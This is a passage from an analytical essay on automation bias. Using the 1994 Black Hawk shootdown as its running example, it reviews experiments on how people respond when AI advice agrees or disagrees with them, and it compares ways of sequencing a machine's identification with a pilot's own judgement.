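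| | Laboratory experiment, 135 people | Online experiment, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence after agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +16 | +16 |
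| Change in confidence among those who held out against disagreement | −9 | −8 |

The laboratory figures allow a rough estimate of how often people gave up right and wrong answers. If first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in all rounds, participants gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. These two rates reproduce the published results:

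reversed: 0.721 × 0.53 + 0.279 × 0.72 ≈ 58%

right afterwards: 0.721 × 0.47 + 0.279 × 0.72 ≈ 54%

Participants therefore had some sense of which answers were shaky. (The same calculation for the online experiment suggests that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which conflicts with the paper's analysis, so the split is only a rough guide.) Participants who held out had also started out more confident, at about 66 on the scale, compared with about 49 for those who gave in.

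Holbrook and colleagues call the reversals overtrust, partly because the robot had admitted that it could make mistakes and then disagreed half the time. But participants could hardly have discovered that the robot was useless, because they never learned which answers were right. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the participant, would have disagreed in about 4.4 of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in about 6. Nobody could reliably notice that difference in a single session. It is reasonable for an unsure person to take advice from a partner who seems competent, and these participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

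The danger remains, because a pilot may be just as unable to tell that a machine is wrong. The robot's appearance also made little difference. When a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, the version closest to a label on a cockpit display, participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers after it disagreed.

### Why agreement is hard to notice as a problem

False confirmation, in which an AI agrees with a person's wrong answer, leaves no change of answer to record, as a switch from right to wrong does, but it can still account for most of the harm. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk that ear infections would recur. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost no physician revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

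Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with help from a real image-recognition program, which was accurate on about half of the images and made serious errors on many of the rest. For the cases where the expert was wrong both times, the researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the program's.

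| | Program wrong in the same direction, within 15 percentage points | Program more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the program's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts appeared to give a program more weight when it shared their error, but three problems make the estimated weights less convincing. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to determine statistically which one the expert followed. The first group also included only cases where the final estimate remained wrong in the same direction, so it left out any expert who had overshot to the other side. Finally, the experts may have forgotten their first estimates after two weeks, in which case they would not have known that the program agreed with them.

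The result for confidence has better support because Holbrook's experiment found the same effect under better controlled conditions. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its agreement contained no information, yet agreement still raised confidence by 16 points.

Agreement can also make people trust the machine itself more. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients and recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more readily when these matched their own diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them.

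Part of this is trivial, since accepting advice that matches your own opinion doesn't require you to change your mind. Part of it is rational. Suppose a psychologist is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and does not know whether an AI is right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the better AI will agree with her on 74 per cent of cases and the worse one on 56 per cent. Agreement is therefore modest evidence, at a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, that she has the better AI. But this reasoning depends on her being right most of the time. If a pilot's flow sheet has misled him, an AI that agrees with him is also wrong, and he will trust it more on the next contact.

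### Experts who give a machine too little weight

Randomly chosen advice swayed most of Holbrook's participants, but professional radiologists gave AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions such as the probability of pneumonia. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, although background information about the patient, which the AI lacked, did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this failure to the radiologists underweighting the AI's prediction and treating it as independent of their own information when the two were related.

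It might seem that these errors would cancel out, since one undervalues the machine and the other overvalues it. The earlier example of the pilot and the image classifier shows why they need not. There the classifier's agreement favours a Hind by only 1.8 to 1, but its disagreement favours a Black Hawk by 9 to 1. A pilot who thinks the classifier is independent will take both answers as evidence of 18 to 1. Suppose he also discounts machines, and uses the square root of the ratio:

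√18 ≈ 4.2

He now gives the machine's agreement more than twice the weight he should, and its disagreement less than half. Both errors favour the opinion he already had.

People who are not radiologists discount AI advice too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) ran an experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation without a probability. It found that participants moved their beliefs toward the advice, but not far enough. They gave the advice more weight the more accurate they believed the AI to be.

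This can be reconciled with Holbrook's results. A radiologist who reports a probability can move slightly towards the AI's estimate, and researchers can measure whether the shift was large enough. Holbrook's participants had to choose between "enemy" and "civilian", so a small change in belief could reverse the answer of anyone who was nearly undecided. Deciding whether to fire is also a choice between two options. A pilot who is nearly certain may become noticeably less certain after a machine disagrees and still fire.

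### When a wrong answer misleads an expert

Experts do not always resist bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with an AI's suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so experience helped a good deal, but even they rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

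The radiologists did not give an answer before they saw the AI's, so the experiment cannot distinguish mistakes the AI caused from mistakes they would have made anyway.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did give unaided estimates first. In about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong prediction from the program. The paper describes this as in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that earlier research found in other medical fields. The experts still performed better overall with the program than without it. A ten-second timer did not make such mistakes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied on the program more.

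The 7 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 53 per cent for Holbrook's participants, because it is a share of all cases, including the many in which the program was right or the expert had already been wrong. The 53 per cent is a share of only those cases in which a person was right and the machine contradicted them. Among cases where the expert was right and the program was wrong, the rate could be much higher than 7 per cent.

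It is also uncertain whether the harm comes from the adviser being a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. In the shootdown, the wingman's "tally two" misled the lead pilot without any advice from a machine. But a machine can give the same wrong answer to every pilot who meets the same kind of helicopter.

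### How the four cases add up

The table gives the best available evidence for each case. The first and last rows use the same finding from Holbrook's experiments, which is how often people kept an answer after the machine agreed with it, with right and wrong answers counted together.

| Person's first answer | Machine's answer | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Holbrook and colleagues: kept 98 to 99% of answers after agreement and became surer |
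| Right | Wrong | Holbrook and colleagues: gave up roughly 53% of right answers in the laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues: went from right to wrong in 7% of all cases |
| Wrong | Right | Holbrook and colleagues: gave up roughly 72% of wrong answers in the laboratory |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Holbrook and colleagues: kept 98 to 99% of answers after agreement and became surer. Rosenbacke: almost no physician revised the diagnosis |

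Whether a machine helps overall depends on how often each case occurs as well as on what people do in it:

mistakes left = mistakes made alone − mistakes rescued + right answers ruined

In the earlier example, pilots mistake 30 of every 100 Black Hawks for Hinds. An independent machine displays the right type for 90 per cent of Black Hawks and "Hind" for 5 per cent. A machine with the pilots' weakness displays "Hind" for half of the 30 helicopters the pilots mistake and the right type for 45 per cent of them. For the other 70, it performs like the independent machine. A third machine is right half the time, like the advisers in the experiments.

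Suppose one group of pilots changes its mind as often as Holbrook's laboratory participants did. Another group is reluctant, and gives up only 5 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, which are invented figures. For the first group and the independent machine, the sum is:

30 − (27 × 0.72) + (3.5 × 0.53) ≈ 12

| Black Hawks mistaken for Hinds, out of 100 | Independent machine | Machine with the pilots' weakness | Machine that is right half the time |
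|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who change their minds readily | 12 | 22 | 38 |
| Reluctant pilots | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Pilots with no machine | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Pilots who readily change their minds when a machine disagrees with them do better with a good machine but worse with a useless one. Reluctant pilots are fairly safe from a bad machine, but they lose most of the benefit of a good one. It is therefore a mistake to judge pilots, or their training, by how often they follow a machine without considering how good it is.

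The machine that shares the pilots' weakness still reduces the number of mistakes, so it would look like a success in a test's average results. But it also confirms the mistake for half of the pilots who have made it. If they react to agreement as Holbrook's participants did, almost all of them will keep their answer and feel surer of it. The table doesn't include the effect of this added confidence, which gives a pilot less reason to make another pass or call the Airborne Command Element, the remaining ways of finding the error in 1994.

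### Whether trained pilots would behave the same way

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their participants were cadets in an introductory international relations course who identified still pictures in a survey. Evidence from working pilots is older and concerns cockpit warnings rather than AI.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator with an automated system that sometimes failed. In one event the system gave a warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received this false warning shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said such a message would not be enough on its own to establish that there was a fire. About two-thirds of them also remembered at least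 one other sign of fire, though the simulator had shown none.

That false memory matters for a visual identification pass. A pilot who glimpses a helicopter for three seconds and then sees "Hind" on the display may later remember five rotor blades or a bubble canopy. He would then count the display and his memory as two pieces of evidence, although the remembered details came from the display.

The engine fire is an imperfect comparison. An airliner can fly on one engine, but an ignored fire can destroy it, so wrongly following the warning was less dangerous than wrongly ignoring it. The F-15 pilots would have risked less by waiting. A second crew member would not necessarily have helped. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), a follow-up experiment by Mosier and colleagues, found that crews of two made such errors about as often as pilots flying alone.

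Skill should give pilots some protection from bad advice. The best performers in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds changed fewer answers, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, and experienced pathologists relied less on the program. But this protection comes from people trusting their own judgement, which also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. The F-15 pilots were skilled at flying but had little practice at recognising Army helicopters from above, so their confidence may have exceeded their ability at this task.

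Experience with the machine could have the opposite effect. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In most of these experiments, participants were using the machine for the first time. A pilot who has seen a fusion display correctly identify hundreds of aircraft will have better reasons to believe it and less practice at catching its mistakes.

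People's accounts of their own independence are a poor guide to how they respond to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. This is some evidence that people resist machines on moral questions, but an aircraft's type is a question of fact, on which people may expect a machine to be better than they are. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also believed that they needed more than a message before doing so.

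Time pressure is another difference, though the pilots in 1994 need not have hurried. Under the ten-second timer, the pathologists' reliance on the program rose from 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 means complete adoption, and their final estimates depended less on whether the program agreed with them. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide may therefore follow whatever the machine displays. A pilot with more time has more chance to question the machine's answer, but also to explain away an answer he dislikes, as the lead pilot did with the one-second friendly reply.

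There is no clear combat case of a crew rejecting a correct machine identification. On the Vincennes, the ship's data showed only a civilian code and a climbing track. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no machine identification to overrule. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless cite the incident as such a case, writing that Aegis had made that identification.

Two details suggest that an AI cue might have corrected the lead pilot. He was unsure enough of the type to ask for confirmation, and in Holbrook's experiments the unsure participants were the ones who changed their minds. Those participants were also readier to reverse a judgement of "enemy" than one of "civilian", which is the change he needed to make. But a display of "Black Hawk" would have contradicted his belief that the helicopters were hostile, which he had not begun to question. None of these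 experiments gave people a flow sheet and a silent radar aircraft that both supported their first answer.

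## Showing the machine's answer before or after the pilot decides

A pilot can compare the machine's answer with his own only if he reached his own first. Designers have four options. The display can show the machine's answer before the pilot looks at the aircraft, while he is looking, after he has recorded his own identification, or only if it differs from the one he recorded.

Radiologists have names for the first three. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls a program a first reader if the doctor only checks its results, a concurrent reader if the doctor sees them while reading the scan, and a second reader if the doctor sees them after reading it.

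### How expectation enters each sequence

If the machine answers before the pilot decides, its answer adds to his expectations. A correct answer of "Black Hawk" would help a pilot who thinks there are no friendly aircraft in the zone, much as people recognised trick playing cards faster once they knew such cards existed. But if the machine wrongly answered "Hind", the pilot would look for a Hind, so the error would also affect the visual pass that was supposed to catch it.

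Showing the machine's answer while the pilot looks at the aircraft is the quickest arrangement. But a pilot with three seconds to look may not know afterwards which details he saw and which he inferred from the display. This happened to the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator never showed.

If the pilot answers before seeing the machine's answer, the flow sheet still shapes what he sees, and he may be as wrong as the lead pilot was in 1994, but the machine has not influenced his answer. If the machine then wrongly identifies the helicopter as a Hind, it can make him surer of a mistake or lead him to abandon a correct answer.

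A display that stays blank when the machine's answer matches the pilot's is meant to avoid that extra confidence. It can only partly succeed, because a pilot who knows how the system works will read a blank display as agreement. The display may also be blank for another reason. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons real systems withhold advice, including an uncertain model and a difficult task. The crew of Gettysburg wrongly read meaning into a missing label. It would be safer for the display to show "no identification" whenever the program has no answer, and for the pilot to treat that as he would a disagreement.

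### Evidence first, context later

Forensic science has a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner forms an opinion from the evidence itself before receiving other information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version also orders the remaining information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, writes that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in its mistaken fingerprint match from the Madrid bombings.

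The need for such a procedure is well supported. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. This result is evidence of the problem but does not measure how many errors the procedure prevents.

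The lead pilot received his evidence in nearly the opposite order. He knew about the flow sheet, the missing replies and the controllers' answers before he looked at the helicopters, and no procedure could have made him forget them. The wingman could still have looked before hearing the lead call "Hind", and if he had then recorded his judgment honestly, he would probably have written "unable to identify".

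Seeing a machine's answer early could have kept the pilots from putting their own uncertainty on record. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for people with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice to only 7 per cent, although it made them more willing to override the advice. A wingman should therefore make his own report before he sees the machine's answer, and "unable to identify" should be one of the choices.

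### Experiments on who answers first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a small obstacle makes people think harder about an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in three out of four pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

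| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | One of the three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering the overall score. But people still did much worse on those pictures than people with no AI. The 27 per cent figure combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants tended to like and trust an arrangement less when they did better with it on the pictures the AI got wrong, so pilots who could choose their own display might choose one that leaves them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

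Medical trials have found smaller differences. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of programs that detect lung nodules, found two studies that compared the sequences. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the program's results after reading the scan on their own than when they saw them during the reading, but they took longer.

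*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, against 75 per cent with ordinary references. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference reliably, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. This is evidence against making people decide first, but the AI alone scored higher than the doctors, so relying on it raised scores on average. A pilot needs to know what happens when the machine is wrong, and an average score doesn't show that.

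In the same trial, the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI's, a fault in the pilot-first sequence that a designer could easily miss. Doctors in the second group pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case, and the AI was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 per cent of cases when it had received them, and in 3 per cent when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a doctor's input can make an AI's recommendations better or worse.

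The pilot's opinion could just as easily influence a fighter's computer. If he marks a contact as hostile and the fusion program counts the mark as evidence, its identification of the contact as a "Hind" is partly based on his judgment. The program should finish and store its answer before it receives his.

### A warning that appears only after the person has answered

German breast screening has used the fourth arrangement on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 260,739 women for whom at least one of two radiologists used an AI program. The radiologist first read the scan unaided. If the radiologist cleared a scan that the program rated highly suspicious, the program showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject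 the warning.

The warning appeared 2,233 times, on fewer than one scan in a hundred. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. About one warning in 11 led to a diagnosis, which is worthwhile when a miss can be fatal and a second look takes little time. Some of the 204 might have been found anyway, by the other radiologist or by a reader who took more care without the program as a backup. Even so, the result shows that experts will reverse a decision they have just made when a program's warnings are rare and mark something they can check.

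The warning worked only against the more dangerous answer. In screening that answer is "healthy", but for a fighter pilot it is "hostile", because a pilot who wrongly calls an aircraft friendly and holds his fire can usually correct the mistake later.

### What should follow a disagreement

People who have already answered usually keep their answer when an AI contradicts it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten sets of data, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer in 34 per cent of cases where it correctly contradicted theirs, and kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong. If the lead pilot had behaved like these participants, he would have kept his call of "Hind" about two times in three after a display showed "Black Hawk".

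The best argument against having the pilot answer first is that doing so anchors him to his answer. A rule can get around this by forbidding him to fire until new evidence settles the matter, even if he still believes he saw a Hind.

Berger and colleagues propose instead that the person and the AI answer separately and that, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. They tested this by recombining answers that people had given without AI, and it beat ordinary AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 71 per cent of the time. But where the AI was wrong, the second person gave a different answer only 47 per cent of the time. Cases that mislead a program evidently tend to mislead people too, and keeping their answers separate does not prevent this.

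A tiebreaker also treats both mistakes as equally bad. The running example shows what this would mean for the two pilots. The lead pilot takes 30 of every 100 Black Hawks and 90 of every 100 Hinds for Hinds. Suppose the wingman is equally accurate, looks without hearing the lead pilot's answer, and makes his own errors independently. With an independent machine, the number of Black Hawks attacked under the tiebreaker rule is:

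1.5 + (28.5 × 0.30) + (3.5 × 0.30) ≈ 11

The 1.5 is the number of helicopters that both the lead pilot and the machine call Hinds. Each of the other terms is the number that only one of them calls Hinds, multiplied by the wingman's chance of agreeing.

| Rule for firing | Black Hawks attacked, independent machine | Black Hawks attacked, machine with the pilots' weakness | Hinds attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
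| Lead pilot decides alone | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Wingman settles any disagreement | 11 | 21 | 97 |
| Pilot and machine must both say "Hind" | 1 or 2 | 15 | 81 |

All figures are out of 100. The tiebreaker gives the best average accuracy, but pilots using it still kill friends in about one encounter in nine, even with a good machine. Requiring agreement nearly eliminates these deaths but lets 19 Hinds go for the moment. The tiebreaker figures are also too favorable, because the fuel tanks that misled the lead pilot would probably mislead the wingman too.

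When the pilot and the machine disagree, the pilot needs evidence that could show which answer is right. If the machine displayed "Black Hawk," he would have a reason to make a slower or closer pass and check for dark green paint. He could also ask the AWACS, "Do you have any Black Hawks near this position?" That question is harder to answer carelessly than a report of a low, slow contact, and he can ask it without telling the controller that he thinks he has found Hinds.

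Writing such a rule down would not be enough, since the pilots did not follow the written rule about reporting to the Airborne Command Element. According to Leveson and colleagues, briefings had also simplified the rules of engagement, and some pilots did not know of particular considerations in them. A rule for disagreements therefore has to be short enough to be briefed in full. It could also be built into the equipment, so that a pilot who wants to fire despite the machine's answer must press a separate switch. This would still let him defend himself while keeping him from overlooking the disagreement.

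### The ten minutes before the first missile

The table applies the four sequences to 14 April, assuming that the fighter's radar had counted the rotor blades soon after the first contact at 11:20.

| Sequence | If the display showed "Black Hawk" | If it showed "Hind" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The lead pilot has about ten minutes to ask who is flying Black Hawks | Everyone hears "Hind" before anyone has looked |
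| Both together | He must take it in during a pass of three or four seconds | He cannot separate it from what he saw |
| Pilot first | It contradicts his call at 11:28, two minutes before the missile | He is surer and probably fires as he did |
| Blank unless the machine disagrees | It contradicts his call at 11:28 | The display stays blank and he probably fires as he did |

A correct answer would have helped most if the machine had shown it before the pilot decided. At 11:21 the AWACS controllers were about to remove the helicopters' symbols from their screens, and a question about Black Hawks might have stopped them. A wrong answer would also have done the most damage at that stage. The lead pilot's early reports gave only a position, height and heading, so the AWACS crew could still work out what was there. If he had reported a Hind at 11:22, they could have started repeating that identification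 six minutes earlier than they did.

The machine's answer need not reach everyone at the same time. The AWACS crew and the Airborne Command Element could have received it at 11:20, and the pilots only after each had reported what he saw. The people who couldn't see the helicopters would then have had some evidence about them, and the answer would not have influenced the pilots' reports. This would have worked only if somebody on the AWACS had acted on the answer, and nobody acted on the friendly IFF replies that appeared there from 11:23.

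Revealing the answer after the pass would not have delayed the attack. According to The National Interest, the lead pilot flew out to a point ten miles northwest of the helicopters after his pass, in a prearranged move to set up the shot. If he kept his speed of 450 knots while the helicopters flew away at 130, going out to ten nautical miles and returning to four would have taken:

10 ÷ (450 + 130) + 6 ÷ (450 − 130) ≈ 0.036 hours, or 130 seconds

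This agrees well with the chronology, in which he had two minutes to read two words on a display before he was in position to fire. Only responding to them, for example by making another pass or calling the Airborne Command Element, would have taken extra time.

### What a delay costs

Waiting is dangerous if the other aircraft can shoot. Another pass on 14 April would have taken 45 seconds. In that time, two fighters flying at each other at a combined 1,000 knots would get 12.5 nautical miles closer. In the German trial, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans with a warning and 30 seconds on scans the program had not classified. They were sitting at a desk, but a pilot alone in a fighter has to handle the disagreement while flying, watching for other aircraft and talking on the radio.

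The risk can be compared with what waiting might save. Take the pilot who expected no friends, and who still thinks there is only a 1.2 per cent chance of a Black Hawk after an independent machine has displayed "Black Hawk". Suppose another look would settle the question. With 26 people in the helicopters, waiting saves 0.012 × 26, or about 0.31 lives on average. It costs the lives of the two F-15 pilots if the helicopters are hostile and use the delay to shoot both fighters down. The two sides balance when the delay adds about a 16 per cent chance of that:

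0.31 ÷ (0.988 × 2) ≈ 16%

Two helicopters flying away at low level posed nothing like that risk. If the contact were instead a single fighter with one person aboard, facing a single F-15, the balance would fall to about 1.2 per cent, and a short delay could easily add that much. (The sum leaves out any harm that an escaping enemy might do to others.)

The machine will also delay some justified shots, and how often depends on who is flying. Suppose pilots meet 1,000 helicopters and must hold fire whenever they identify one as a Hind but an independent machine does not.

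| | 95% of helicopters friendly | 95% of helicopters hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Holds that protect a Black Hawk | 271 | 14 |
| Holds that delay a shot at a Hind | 4 or 5 | 86 |

Nearly every hold would be right in a zone like northern Iraq, but six in seven would be wrong in a war against an enemy with many helicopters, and pilots there would soon learn to override the machine. They would find that habit hard to drop when they moved to a quieter zone. Commanders therefore need to set the rule for each operation, as they do with rules of engagement, and tell pilots how often to expect a false warning.

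Pilots may be more willing to question a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first opinions from either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, at least partly because it made more mistakes than the radiologists it replaced. The wingman in 1994 did not challenge his lead pilot's identification of the helicopters as Hinds, but he might have been more willing to challenge the same identification from a machine.

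### When the pilot sees only the display

All of this assumes that the pilot has something of his own to report. In combat beyond visual range he cannot see the other aircraft, and everything he knows about it comes from his briefing, the radio and the same display that shows the machine's answer. If he had to record a judgement first, he would be writing down his expectation. On 14 April he would have written that there were no friendly aircraft in the area, and writing it down would only have committed him to that belief.

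At ranges where the pilot cannot see the aircraft, the separate judgement has to come from another source. The AWACS has its own radar and interrogator, and its crew can report what they have at a position before they hear how the fighter's computer has identified it. Two systems aboard the fighter can also be checked against each other if they use different physical signals, such as rotor echoes and IFF replies. The display has to show their results separately, instead of merging them into one symbol, so that the pilot can see any disagreement.

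A better arrangement is possible when the target is a slow helicopter in clear weather, because the fighters can fly close enough to look at it. The machine's early answer can prompt the AWACS crew to ask questions while the pilots are still 40 miles away, and the pilots' own reports can then test that answer. An enemy fighter armed with long-range missiles may leave no time for a close look, so the sensors have to be checked against each other before the pilot is within range of those missiles.
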